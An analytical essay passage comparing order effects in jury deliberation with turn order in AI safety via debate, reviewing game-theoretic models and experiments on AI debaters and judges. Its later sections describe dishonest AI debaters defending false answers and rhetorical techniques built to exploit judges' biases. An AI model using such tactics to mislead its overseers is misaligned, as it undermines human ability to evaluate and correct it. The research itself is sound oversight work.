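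Suppose the foreperson, the juror who chairs the discussion, asks for a show of hands in the first five minutes. Everyone now knows who is on which side. A juror who voted guilty brings up the eyewitness, a juror who voted not guilty answers with the friend, and the jurors treat each fact as a point for one side. The undecided jurors join the larger group, so the next vote is nine to three. The three hold out for a while, then give way one by one. The last agrees after an hour, perhaps without being convinced. If the law requires only ten votes, the jury can return a verdict while two jurors still disagree.

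Now suppose the foreperson suggests going through the evening in order. One juror remembers the time the eyewitness gave, and another remembers that the friend was unsure when the man left her. Somebody points out that both witnesses could be right, because he could have left the friend at half past nine and reached the house by ten. The jurors discuss what he was doing there and why he left town. Some change their minds without saying so, because they never announced a position. After an hour and a half they turn to the judge's definition of burglary and check their account against it. They then vote for the first time, ten to two, and spend another half hour on the two jurors' doubts.

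Both juries might convict, but the jury that voted first treated the two witnesses as contradicting each other, because each witness belonged to a side, and never noticed that their accounts were compatible.

### What the 69 juries did

The real jurors watched the film of the Johnson stabbing case. They were 828 volunteers from jury pools in three Massachusetts counties, and each wrote down a preferred verdict before deliberating. The researchers randomly told a third of the juries that all twelve members had to agree, a third that ten had to, and a third that eight had to. They then coded every remark the jurors made. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, a review of the book, gives the results:

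| | All 12 must agree | 10 must agree | 8 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 0 juries | 5 juries | 1 jury |
| Second-degree murder | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Manslaughter | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Not guilty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No verdict | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average deliberation | 138 minutes | 103 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Average number of dissenters when the jury reached a verdict | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Juries that did not need unanimity voted sooner and were slightly more likely to adopt the verdict-driven style. Moss (1984), in his *Book Review* of the same work, reports that they also discussed the evidence and the law much less thoroughly. Members of small factions spoke less in these juries, and the researchers found the atmosphere more adversarial, "even combative". A majority that needs only eight or ten votes has little reason to answer every juror's objections.

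In juries that had to be unanimous, about a quarter of the requests for further instructions, a quarter of jurors' corrections of one another's errors and a third of the discussion of reasonable doubt came after one faction had reached eight members. A jury under the eight-vote rule could have stopped at that point. In more than 30% of the unanimous juries, the final verdict was not the one the faction of eight had favoured.

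Hastie and his co-authors thought first-degree murder was an untenable verdict in this case. Six juries returned it, none of which had to be unanimous, and Moss reports that all six had seriously misunderstood the judge's definitions of the verdicts. Cutting discussion short could plausibly lead to such mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin. If the rule made no difference, all six verdicts would still fall among the 46 non-unanimous juries about 8% of the time. The juries that needed ten votes also happened to start with more jurors who favoured first-degree murder, 28% compared with 21% in the unanimous juries.

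The researchers compared juries with similar starting points to allow for this. Among juries that began with at least four members in favour of first-degree murder, none of the five unanimous juries returned that verdict, while four of the eleven non-unanimous juries did. The difference is in the direction they expected, but chance alone would put all four of those verdicts in the non-unanimous group about 18% of the time.

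Saltzburg also doubts that anyone can call one verdict correct, because he thinks a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four and the experts who advised the researchers may have been influenced by the second-degree verdict in the original trial. He adds that most of the mock jurors had served before and probably knew that unanimity was normal, so they may have taken the instruction that eight votes were enough as a hint to stop at eight. He suggests repeating the experiment with an instruction that majority and minority must consider each other's views before the jury returns a verdict.

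A larger British experiment, the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, gives some independent evidence about the decision rule. In it, 863 people in 64 juries watched a filmed rape or assault trial, and half the juries could decide by a simple majority. Victim Support Scotland summarises one finding as suggesting that requiring unanimity or near-unanimity might lead more jurors to favour acquittal. This fits the idea that unanimity makes verdicts less harsh, although 64 juries are too few to detect anything but large differences in juries' verdicts.

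### Why an early vote should affect the stories

In Saltzburg's reading of the book, evidence-driven juries tend to work towards one group story, while verdict-driven juries develop individual members' stories and push early for votes on them. When jurors discuss the events first, they discover where they have filled gaps in the story differently. Two jurors who assumed different motives, for example, will find out when the discussion reaches that point in the story. Jurors can then keep the better inference or combine parts of each version.

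A juror who has just voted in front of eleven strangers has a reason to defend the vote. No one has a similar reason to bring up facts that fit neither side, and conceding a point can look like losing. Even an honest summary of the evidence may be one-sided because of a coherence shift.

Experiments on voting within juries support part of this argument. Devine and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which juries that voted secretly changed their minds quickly at first and more slowly later, while juries that voted openly did the reverse. This would be expected if people are reluctant to reverse a public vote until others do. In later studies by James Davis and colleagues, jurors voted one after another in evenly split juries of six. When three people had already voted guilty in an early poll, the fourth, who favoured acquittal, was five times as likely to switch as a juror who voted at the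 same time as everyone else. This did not happen when the poll came after a few minutes of discussion. But jurors who favoured conviction gave way to earlier votes for acquittal whether the poll was early or late, and more so when it was late.

The Tucson juries showed that public positions do not bind people completely, and an early vote also has advantages. It lets jurors see where they disagree, so they can spend less time on undisputed facts. It can also help members of a minority find one another. Kameda and Sugimori (1995) tested the effect of bringing minority members together in juries of six that had split four to two over a death sentence. Some juries first met in two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group. These juries never chose death and generally failed to agree, while juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose death. Devine and colleagues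 expect evidence-driven discussion to help minorities by giving them time to recognise their allies, but a quick show of hands would identify those allies sooner.

### Assigning juries a style

In *Inside the Jury*, each jury chose its own style, so the style may have resulted from what the jurors already thought. To find out whether style changes the stories, a researcher has to assign it. Reardon (2008) did this in a doctoral dissertation, *Jury decision making and the Story Model*, and also varied the order of the evidence. The participants, some of them students and others members of the community, watched a videotaped trial, judged guilt and wrote an account of what had happened. They then deliberated for about 30 minutes in one of the two styles, and afterward judged guilt and wrote an account again.

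As in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, one side or the other presented its case in story order. Reardon measured how consistently participants' accounts favoured the prosecution. The table shows whose evidence was in story order when these pro-prosecution accounts were more consistent:

| | Verdict-driven juries | Evidence-driven juries |
|---|---|---|
| Students | The prosecution's | The defence's |
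| Community members | The defence's | The prosecution's |

The story model predicts "the prosecution's" in all four cells, because story order should make a side's account easier to build. If evidence-driven discussion helped jurors reconstruct both stories whatever the order, the effect of order should have been weaker in evidence-driven juries. Neither pattern appeared. Deliberation style did make a difference, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of participant, and no theory of deliberation explains why.

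Perhaps students and other citizens do respond differently to an assigned style. But an interaction among three factors can easily arise by chance, especially in a study with several measures of consistency, so this one needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Reardon also found that some of the consistency measures influenced judgments of guilt, which gives some support to the idea that order and style affect verdicts through the stories. The experiment varied the arrangement of each side's evidence, so it didn't test whether going first helps.

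Kameda (1991) also assigned juries a procedure, in a civil case with two legal criteria. As Devine and colleagues describe it, members of some juries made personal judgments before discussion, while in other juries the group considered the two criteria one at a time. Juries that began with personal judgments found the defendant liable more often when the law required both criteria, and less often when either one was enough.

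Counting votes would produce the opposite result. Suppose that four of six jurors think a company was careless, four think its product caused the injury, and only two believe both. If they vote on the verdict, the company wins by four to two. If they settle each question by majority, the company loses on both and is liable. Deciding question by question should therefore make liability more likely when the law requires both criteria. Discussion may have changed people's minds, which the count ignores. But the reviewers call the personal-judgment procedure "elemental", which much better describes deciding element by element, so they may have swapped the two descriptions. Either way, the procedure changed the verdicts, and the experiment is better evidence than Reardon's that how a jury organises its work can matter.

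### What the first vote predicts

For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the majority on the first ballot prevailed more than 90% of the time. They concluded that deliberation mostly confirms what the jurors already think. If they were right, it would hardly matter whether a jury starts from the evidence or from a vote.

Juries do not always take their first ballot at the start, however. Sandys and Dillehay (1995), in *First-Ballot Votes, Predeliberation Dispositions, and Final Verdicts in Jury Trials*, interviewed people who had served on felony juries and also found that first ballots predicted verdicts very well. But they thought jurors had probably influenced one another before the ballot, so the votes did not simply record the opinions jurors had brought into the room. An evidence-driven jury first votes after most of the discussion,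 so that vote would predict the verdict even if the discussion had changed every juror's mind.

The 90% figure also doesn't count some changes that matter a great deal to a defendant. Kalven and Zeisel sorted first ballots into conviction and acquittal, so a jury that moves from first-degree murder to manslaughter still counts as one whose majority for conviction won. This may be why their result differs so much from that of *Inside the Jury*, where factions of eight often failed to get the verdict they wanted.

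Changes of this kind need not mean that the jurors found a better story. In the Johnson case, only 24% of jurors began by favouring second-degree murder, but 39 of the 69 juries chose it. Saltzburg takes this as proof that deliberation produced something different from the jurors' individual views. But when the jurors who had a preference are ranked from harshest to most lenient, the middle one favours second-degree murder. A jury that merely compromised on its middle member's verdict would often have chosen it, whichever style it used.

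Stasser and colleagues (1984) set up juries with a two-thirds majority and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors' changes of mind followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the original split. If this is typical, majorities usually win largely because more people argue for their side. A jury that works through all the evidence before anyone takes sides might produce a more balanced set of arguments, and so might be more likely to reverse its initial majority. Devine and colleagues name deliberation style as one of the most likely explanations for the one trial in ten in which the majority loses, but they don't have direct evidence for it.

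In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Garvey, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues analysed the first votes of 3,000 jurors in four large American cities and found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty when the evidence against the defendant was stronger. A jury that votes early and follows the result is therefore often following the evidence. Whether a jury starts from the evidence or from a vote should matter most in close cases, where the first vote can easily go either way.

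NIJ Journal's *Why Do Hung Juries Hang?* (2004) summarizes research on 382 felony trials in the same four cities. It reports that *hung juries*, which cannot agree on a verdict, took their first vote earlier than juries that reached one, on average within the first ten minutes. They were also less likely to have a large majority on that vote.

Early votes may harden disagreement, but there are two other explanations for this pattern. A jury that first votes after an hour will have a larger majority than one that votes after ten minutes anyway, because its members' opinions have already begun to converge. Also, a jury that can tell it is divided may vote early to find out how badly. The researchers examined 46 of the hung juries and judged that weak evidence was the main reason in 27 of them. Poor deliberation was never the main reason, though it contributed in more than a quarter. In these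 data, deliberation style is at most a secondary cause of deadlock.

It is also unclear how well the two labels, evidence-driven and verdict-driven, describe real juries. Mixed was the most common style in *Inside the Jury*, while a 1984 study by Cowan and colleagues that sorted juries into the two pure styles found equal numbers of each. A jury might take a quick vote, find that it is split, and then spend two hours on the evidence. If such a jury does as well as one that never voted early, then what matters is whether the jurors eventually go through the evidence together.

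### Does deliberation shrink an order effect or magnify it?

The earlier calculation, in which deliberation magnified a ten-point order effect, assumed that majorities always win, but they don't. Devine and colleagues combined the available studies, most of them with mock juries, and estimate that a jury of twelve will probably acquit if seven or fewer members favour conviction at the start, and probably convict if ten or more do. With eight or nine, the result is a toss-up.

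This lean towards acquittal changes how much an order effect grows. Treat "probably" as "always" and the toss-ups as even chances, and suppose the jurors form their opinions independently:

| Chance that each juror favours conviction | Juries that convict |
|---|---|
| 45% | 6% |
| 55% | 17% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 70% | 49% |

A ten-point shift among jurors barely grows in a case that leans slightly towards the defence, but more than doubles in one that leans towards the prosecution. The table may understate the growth in balanced cases, because real juries seem less lenient than mock ones. Among juries that split evenly on the first ballot, 5 of 10 convicted in Kalven and Zeisel's study and 71% of 24 in Sandys and Dillehay's. The same arithmetic would apply to any panel that votes, including one made up of debate judges.

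The calculation leaves out what jurors say to each other, which could reduce the effect. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at reviewing the facts and catching their members' factual errors, though poor at understanding the law. If recency comes from forgetting, a jury that goes back through the trial in order should recover much of the early evidence. This review would help less if recency comes from the contrast effect, because jurors may remember the early witnesses perfectly and still give them too little weight. Kerr and Jung's experiment with mid-trial discussion suggests that more talk about early evidence can make recency worse.

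The order in which jurors vote and consider charges during deliberation also affects verdicts. Among Davis and colleagues' evenly split juries, 75% acquitted when the members who favoured acquittal voted first, 69% when everyone voted simultaneously, and 61% when the members who favoured conviction voted first. In another experiment, juries considered three charges in descending or ascending order of seriousness. They convicted on the middle charge more often when they started with the most serious one.

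In the Johnson film, the defence lawyer postponed the opening statement until the prosecution had finished. About 9% of the jurors favoured acquittal before deliberating, but none of the 69 juries acquitted. Saltzburg speculates that delaying the defence's story may have made the juries more willing to convict. The study cannot test this because every jury watched the same film.

Few experiments have varied both the order of the evidence and the way juries deliberate, and one obvious reason is the number of volunteers required. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between juries that convict 35% of the time and juries that convict 50% of the time, a researcher comparing two orders of evidence would need about 170 juries for each, or roughly 4,000 volunteers in total for 12-person juries. Comparing the two styles of deliberation as well would take at least twice as many.

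## Sequential and simultaneous turns in AI debate

Testing one change to the order of a trial can take thousands of volunteers, but two AI systems can easily repeat a debate in any order. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a format in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the debate is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

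A debater has to see a lie before refuting it. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to about a million. The judge cannot count them, but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Bob chooses each move in response to the claim Alice has just made.

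Irving and his co-authors show that perfect players who take turns can settle any question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took (the class PSPACE). A judge who checks a single argument can settle only questions whose answers have a short proof (the class NP). Irving and his co-authors call this an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect players.

Irving and colleagues also saw a drawback to taking turns. In their one experiment, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The second player has an edge in such a game, because if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel at every turn. The honest player won more often when it moved second.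 Irving and colleagues list three remedies: the debaters could write at the same time, they could debate twice with the roles reversed, or one side could get extra points, as in the board game Go. They warn that writing at the same time may make the game noisier or harder for AI systems to learn.

### What each debater has read

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines the two formats. In a *sequential debate*, the second debater in each round sees the first debater's argument from that round before writing. In a *simultaneous debate*, both debaters see only the earlier rounds. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a mixed format, with simultaneous opening statements and sequential turns after that. The table shows what the debaters, Alice and Bob, have read before writing each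 text in a three-round debate. A1 is Alice's first text, B1 is Bob's first, and so on.

| Text | Sequential | Simultaneous | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| B1 | A1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| A2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| B2 | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1, A2 |
| A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| B3 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 |

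Before each of her turns, Alice has read the same texts in every format, and only what Bob has read changes. In the sequential format, he answers all three of her texts while she answers two of his, and nobody answers B3. In the simultaneous format, each answers two of the other's texts, and nobody answers A3 or B3.

A lawyer who speaks last may gain from recency, from the chance to reply, and from the freedom to exaggerate. Simultaneous turns remove only the advantage of replying. The judge still reads the final texts one after the other, and Alice's always comes first in Kenton and colleagues' transcripts. Both debaters are also free to exaggerate at the end, because Bob can no longer expose a false claim in Alice's last turn, A3. Kenton and colleagues suspected that sequential turns might favour Bob, but found no significant difference between the formats.

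Simultaneous turns also slow the exchange. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could point to a false half only in the round after Alice stated it, and Alice could split that half only a round later. If each made one move at a time, 20 splits would take about 40 rounds instead of 20.

In the mixed format, the debaters were people who had read a short story. The judge had not read it and could see only the passages they quoted. After the opening statements, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge decided to stop. The judge saw the two latest speeches only when both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have been a clue.

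Debater B still had the advantage of replying within each round and could still have the last word, but neither debater knew which round would be the last. In a debate of fixed length, debaters know when they can exaggerate without a response, whereas here the judge might ask for another round. However, the judge might also end the debate too early. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning.

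### When the last speaker wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out how much speaking last can be worth in a simplified game called *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers at the same time and then take turns, in a random order, revealing one feature per turn. Lying doesn't pay, because the opponent can point out a lie and the judge can check it. At the end the judge works out a belief from the revealed features by Bayes' rule, and each debater's score is:

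|final belief − opponent's answer| − |final belief − own answer|

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A computer program may have two flaws, and a separate patch could make each one harmless. The judge gives each flaw and each patch an independent 10% chance of being in the program. In fact the program has both flaws and both patches, so it is safe and the true answer is 1. Each debater can reveal one fact.

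- If the debater arguing that the program is unsafe speaks last, the other debater reveals one patch, and the reply reveals the other flaw. The judge thinks there is only a 10% chance that this flaw has its patch, and ends at 0.10.
- If the debater arguing that the program is safe speaks last, the opponent reveals a flaw and the reply reveals its patch. The only remaining risk is that the other flaw is there without its patch, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The judge ends at 0.91.

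Whoever speaks last wins, although every statement is true and the judge has updated correctly on each one.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the debaters' best answers are all those between these two final beliefs, here from 0.10 to 0.91. When both answers are in that range, the second speaker's score equals the gap between them, so answers of 0.3 and 0.8 give the second speaker 0.5. The true answer, 1, is outside the range. An honest debater who gives it against an opponent who answers 0.5 scores 0.32 when speaking second and −0.50 when speaking first, an average loss of 0.09.

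The debate's error can be as large as the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range, which here is 0.90. Someone who doesn't know the truth can still tell that the worst error is at least 0.81/2, or about 0.4, because any number is at least half the range's width from one of its ends. Kovařík and Carey derive a rule of thumb from this: if reversing the order of speaking makes a significant difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from *truth-promoting*, where truth-promoting means that the best strategies lead to true answers.

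In this example the debate is too short. With two turns each, the debater arguing that the program is safe can reveal both patches, and the judge reaches 1 in either order. More generally, the gap disappears if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that matter, because either one can then reveal them all.

Simultaneous turns make the debate fair but not more accurate. With one turn each and the answers "safe" and "unsafe", the honest debater has to guess which flaw the opponent will mention and reveals the right patch half the time. The judge is therefore right in half of these debates, the same proportion as when the debaters take turns in a random order. The result now depends on a guess, which is the kind of noise that Irving and his co-authors expected.

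The rule of thumb works in only one direction, because a debate can reach the same wrong answer in either order. Suppose a claim is true only if two conditions hold, the judge gives each a 1% chance, and both do hold. With one turn each, the debater defending the claim can reveal only one condition, and the opponent reveals something irrelevant. Whoever goes first, the judge ends up giving the claim a 1% chance, which is almost as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey use a similar question to show how badly a debate can fail when it is even one turn too short.

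Order also makes no difference when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because each debater presents the strongest ones available. This doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, and five others each halve them. After each debater presents one piece, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour, though all six pieces together would make them 8 to 1 against.

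### What economists found

Economists had asked which format is better before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a question with five equally important aspects, each of which supports one of two debaters. The debater with at least three aspects should win. The debaters know all five, but the listener knows none and can hear only two arguments. Each argument is a true statement that a particular aspect supports the speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that produce the fewest mistakes over the 32 possible combinations, counting a coin toss as half a mistake:

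| Procedure | Fewest mistakes |
|---|---|
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 |
| Each makes one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One makes an argument and the other replies | 3 |

The best sequential rule specifies which replies count. For example, if the first debater cites aspect 1, the second wins only by citing aspect 2, and if the first cites aspect 3, the second must cite aspect 4. A debater who cannot give the required reply reveals that the required aspect also supports the opponent, so the listener learns more than the arguments state. When debaters speak at the same time, the listener cannot demand a particular reply. Under the best simultaneous rule given, ten of the 32 cases are decided by a coin toss. Going last is not an advantage under the best sequential rule, since two of its three mistakes favour the first speaker.

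Applying such a strange rule exactly is a lot to ask of a listener. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a rule that people could state in ordinary language, using five cities as the aspects. The second debater had to answer evidence about a Far Eastern city with evidence about another, and evidence about any other city with evidence about one outside the Far East. This rule led to seven mistakes, more than the best rule for a single speaker. People do seem to expect a reply to match the evidence it answers, though. When 38 students had to answer evidence about Bangkok, half chose Manila rather than Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels, although location was irrelevant to the question.

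Glazer and Rubinstein mention another procedure that is closer to AI debate. One debater lists three aspects, and the other wins by showing that one of them does not support the first debater. This procedure never produces a mistake and takes only two moves. It has to be sequential, since the second debater cannot challenge a list before seeing it.

In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their speakers choose which investigations to carry out, and the results are public. One example is a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which each side's economist analysed the same data and released rebuttals of the other's reports. Li and Norman find that sequential persuasion is never more informative than simultaneous persuasion, and is always less informative when there are two possible states of the world. Slides by Hu and Sobel (2018), *Sequential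 Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, suggest that this is because speakers who know what others have reported have weaker incentives to disclose.

This result is weaker support for simultaneous turns in debate than it may seem, even though a judge who chooses between two answers is also deciding between two states of the world. Li and Norman's speakers can have any mixture of shared and opposed interests, so they may prefer to leave something hidden. In a debate where one side's win is the other's loss, either side could secure the full-information result by revealing everything, so neither can do better than that by going first or last. Li and Norman also give a condition under which speakers reveal everything whatever the order of turns.

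Li and Norman note that their model also puts no limit on how much a speaker can convey in one turn. Extra rounds of counterargument therefore add almost nothing, which they admit may seem odd for debates and legal proceedings. AI debate exists because the judge cannot take in everything the debaters know, so models that allow only a few arguments are a better guide to it. Those models give some support to sequential turns, if the debate is long enough or the judge follows a good rule.

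### A judge without order effects

All three models make strong assumptions about the listener:

| Model | How the listener decides | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Kovařík and Carey | By Bayes' rule, from the features revealed | Ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing those features |
| Glazer and Rubinstein | By a fixed rule, applied without error | Hears only two arguments, both true |
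| Li and Norman | By Bayes' rule, from all the results | Starts with the same beliefs as the speakers and can absorb any amount of information |

These listeners have no order bias. They would reach the same decision if they read the finished arguments in reverse, knowing who had made each one. Any advantage from speaking last in these models therefore comes from being able to choose a reply. Mock jurors usually give more weight to what comes last even when nobody is replying, and a debate judge might do the same.

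In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study a listener whose belief moves only part of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives. A single speaker never gains by giving a Bayesian listener information in stages, but often gains by doing so with this listener. If the listener starts at 0.5 and always moves halfway, evidence that multiplies the odds by 9 raises the belief to 0.70, where a Bayesian would reach 0.90. If the speaker splits that evidence into two pieces that each multiply the odds by 3, the listener ends at 0.73. This listener also gives slightly more weight to later evidence, much as a juror who neglects base rates does.

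With a biased judge, reversing the order still reveals an error but no longer identifies its cause. A juror who followed the belief-adjustment formula ended at 0.32 or 0.68, depending on the order of two equally strong items. Whatever the truth is, at least one of those figures is wrong by 0.18 or more. Averaging them gives 0.50, the Bayesian answer. In the program debate, averaging 0.10 and 0.91 also gives about 0.50, but the true answer is 1. Averaging can therefore cancel a judge's bias, but it cannot supply the arguments that a short debate left out. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring might favour the first speaker in some real debates. If so, it could cancel the last speaker's advantage, and reversing the order would then fail to expose a bad debate.

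Irving and his co-authors also suggest that the method isn't working if the judge still changes sides after each new statement at the end of a debate. Researchers can check for this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. But asking mock jurors for repeated judgments often increased recency effects, so the extra questions could cause some of the changes.

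## What AI debate experiments show about speaking order

Game theory can show what a debater gains by speaking last to a listener who weighs every argument correctly, but only experiments can show how real judges respond to speaking order. Few AI debate experiments have measured this directly. An AI judge favoured the second debater in one experiment, and human judges favoured the first in another. Both experiments confounded speaking order with another factor, so neither is secure evidence that order caused the preference.

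### Why accuracy can hide an order effect

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between debates with sequential and simultaneous turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters before AI judges of different strengths, using nine sets of 128 questions with known answers.

But accuracy is a poor measure of an advantage for the second speaker. Suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time if order made no difference, and speaking second adds nine percentage points to either side's chance of winning. The honest debater then wins 84% of the debates in which it speaks second and 66% of those in which it speaks first. If it speaks first half the time, the judge is still right in 75% of debates, but the second speaker wins 59% of them, because it wins 84% when honest and 34% when dishonest.

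These judges may also have made little use of replies. Accuracy did not change significantly when the debates were cut from three rounds to one, which leaves no replies when the debaters write at the same time. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had got wrong. They traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own logical errors, and found that the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. With a judge like this, the second debater gains little from an extra reply.

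Many of the judges leaned towards the answer in one position, more so in debates than in the other supervision methods that Kenton and colleagues tested. Judging every question in both orders did not significantly change accuracy, as one would expect if the lean favours the true answer about as often as the false one. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for the reversed order, so a verdict could change because the arguments had changed. A *position swap* would instead show the judge the same arguments with the two sides' order reversed.

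### An AI judge that favoured the second debater

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, counted how often the second debater won. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters took turns giving three speeches each, and a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read the finished transcript and chose a side.

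Each of the six pairings of debaters produced 290 debates, two per question, with each model speaking first once. If order made no difference, the second debater should win about 145 of the 290, and would win more than 162 by chance only about one time in 50. In five of the six pairings, the second debater's total was far above what chance would produce. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates. When one model usually wins from either position, the second debater's total is closer to half.

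However, the debater who spoke first had also chosen which side to defend. Before each debate, Carro and colleagues gave one model the question and a description of the judge. They had written the description to clash with the model's own views, which they had measured by asking it the same questions repeatedly. The model picked a stance and made the opening speech, and its opponent got the other stance and spoke second. Then the opponent made its own choice, and the debate ran again with the opponent opening. The judge that decided the debates did not have the described personality and was instructed to be objective.

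One of the dilemmas is whether a web developer should disable a social network's privacy settings to make money from the data. Suppose that both debaters think this is wrong, and that the judge is described as caring mainly about profit. The opening debater may then choose to defend disabling the settings, which leaves the second debater with the position that both models hold. A judge with ordinary views will probably agree with the second debater. If the models then swap roles, the new opener may make the same choice and lose too. The second debater would win both times because of the position it defended, rather than because it spoke second.

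Two of the study's other findings suggest that this often happened. The models abandoned their own views much more often when they had a description of the judge, and they won more often when they defended their own views. If openers tended to give up the stance they believed in and second debaters tended to inherit it, we would expect second debaters to win more often even if speaking order had no effect.

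Carro and colleagues say that the assignment of sides cannot explain the imbalance because each debater argued both stances and opened at least once, but their procedure does not support this. When both models chose the same stance, the second debater always defended the other one. When the models chose opposite stances, each defended the same side in both debates, and only the order changed. Those pairs of debates isolate the effect of order, but the paper reports only the totals.

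The judge's consistency limits how large the effect of order alone could be. On average, 86% of the 12 verdicts on a question went to the same stance. If each stance had spoken second in half of the debates, the judge's preference for a stance would have given the second debater about half of the wins. Order could have raised that share to at most about 64%, by accounting for all of the 14% of verdicts that went the other way. Because the judge was this consistent and all five significant pairings used the same questions and the same judge, they are not five independent findings.

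The instructions also differed slightly, in that only the opening debater had to end its first speech without a summary, because more rounds would follow. This probably matters less than the choice of stance, but it also favours the second debater.

Even with these flaws, the choice of format may affect which debater looks more persuasive. In Carro and colleagues' ratings, which are based on wins and losses, Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in sequential debates (−54 against −60) but well behind it in simultaneous ones (−88 against −35). Models could not choose their stance in the simultaneous debates, so the format was again not the only difference.

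### Human judges who favoured the first side

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to each judge one debate about a detective story. One side accused the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One side accuses a guest whose high heels would have marked the bedroom carpet, and the other accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

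A language model wrote six speeches for each debate. Each side retold the facts, made its accusation, then answered the other side's accusation, and the same side went first at every stage. The judges, who had not read the story, read the speeches in order, gave one verdict at the end and earned a small bonus if it was right. In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues also gave one side a rhetorical technique meant to exploit a bias, and these techniques shifted verdicts modestly towards that side.

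People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who judged debates without the added techniques, the figures were 75% and 32%. In those debates, 71% of people chose the side that spoke first and 51% chose the side that was right, so speaking order predicted verdicts better than the true culprit's identity did.

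Liu and colleagues write that they balanced the speaking order so that they could estimate its effect without confounding, but they balanced it across the four stories, not within them. The true culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing 63% with 41% means comparing two pairs of stories. The table shows how the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed did on each story. Its last column uses votes from the website that published the mysteries, where readers see the whole story. It gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to either of the two suspects.

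| Story | When the culprit's accuser spoke | Debate judges who were right | Readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% |

The trophy and briefcase stories had the same speaking order, but accuracy differed between them by 22 points, about as much as the overall gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to order. Accuracy clearly varies between stories for other reasons too. With only four stories, the two with the highest accuracy would both have the culprit's accuser speaking first one time in six even if order had no effect. The study's significance test gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats the 369 verdicts as if each person had judged a different story.

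The readers' votes make the order effect more believable. On average, 72% of the votes went to the culprit in the two stories where the accuser spoke second and 68% in the other two, so the first two stories were not harder for people who read them in full. The trophy case was the easiest of the four for readers, yet only half of the debate judges got it right. The votes are an imperfect check, because the debate judges saw only the facts the debaters presented. The wrong side may have had better speeches in the two debates where the accuser spoke second.

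Six AI models also judged the four debates without added techniques, and their verdicts are a check on the speeches themselves. Liu and colleagues used the models to screen their material. They had planned to compare models with people but did not analyse the data. The verdicts are in their paper, however, and a simple count gives this:

| When the culprit's accuser spoke | People who were right | AI verdicts that were right |
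|---|---|---|
| First | 24 of 32 (75%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Second | 13 of 40 (32%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

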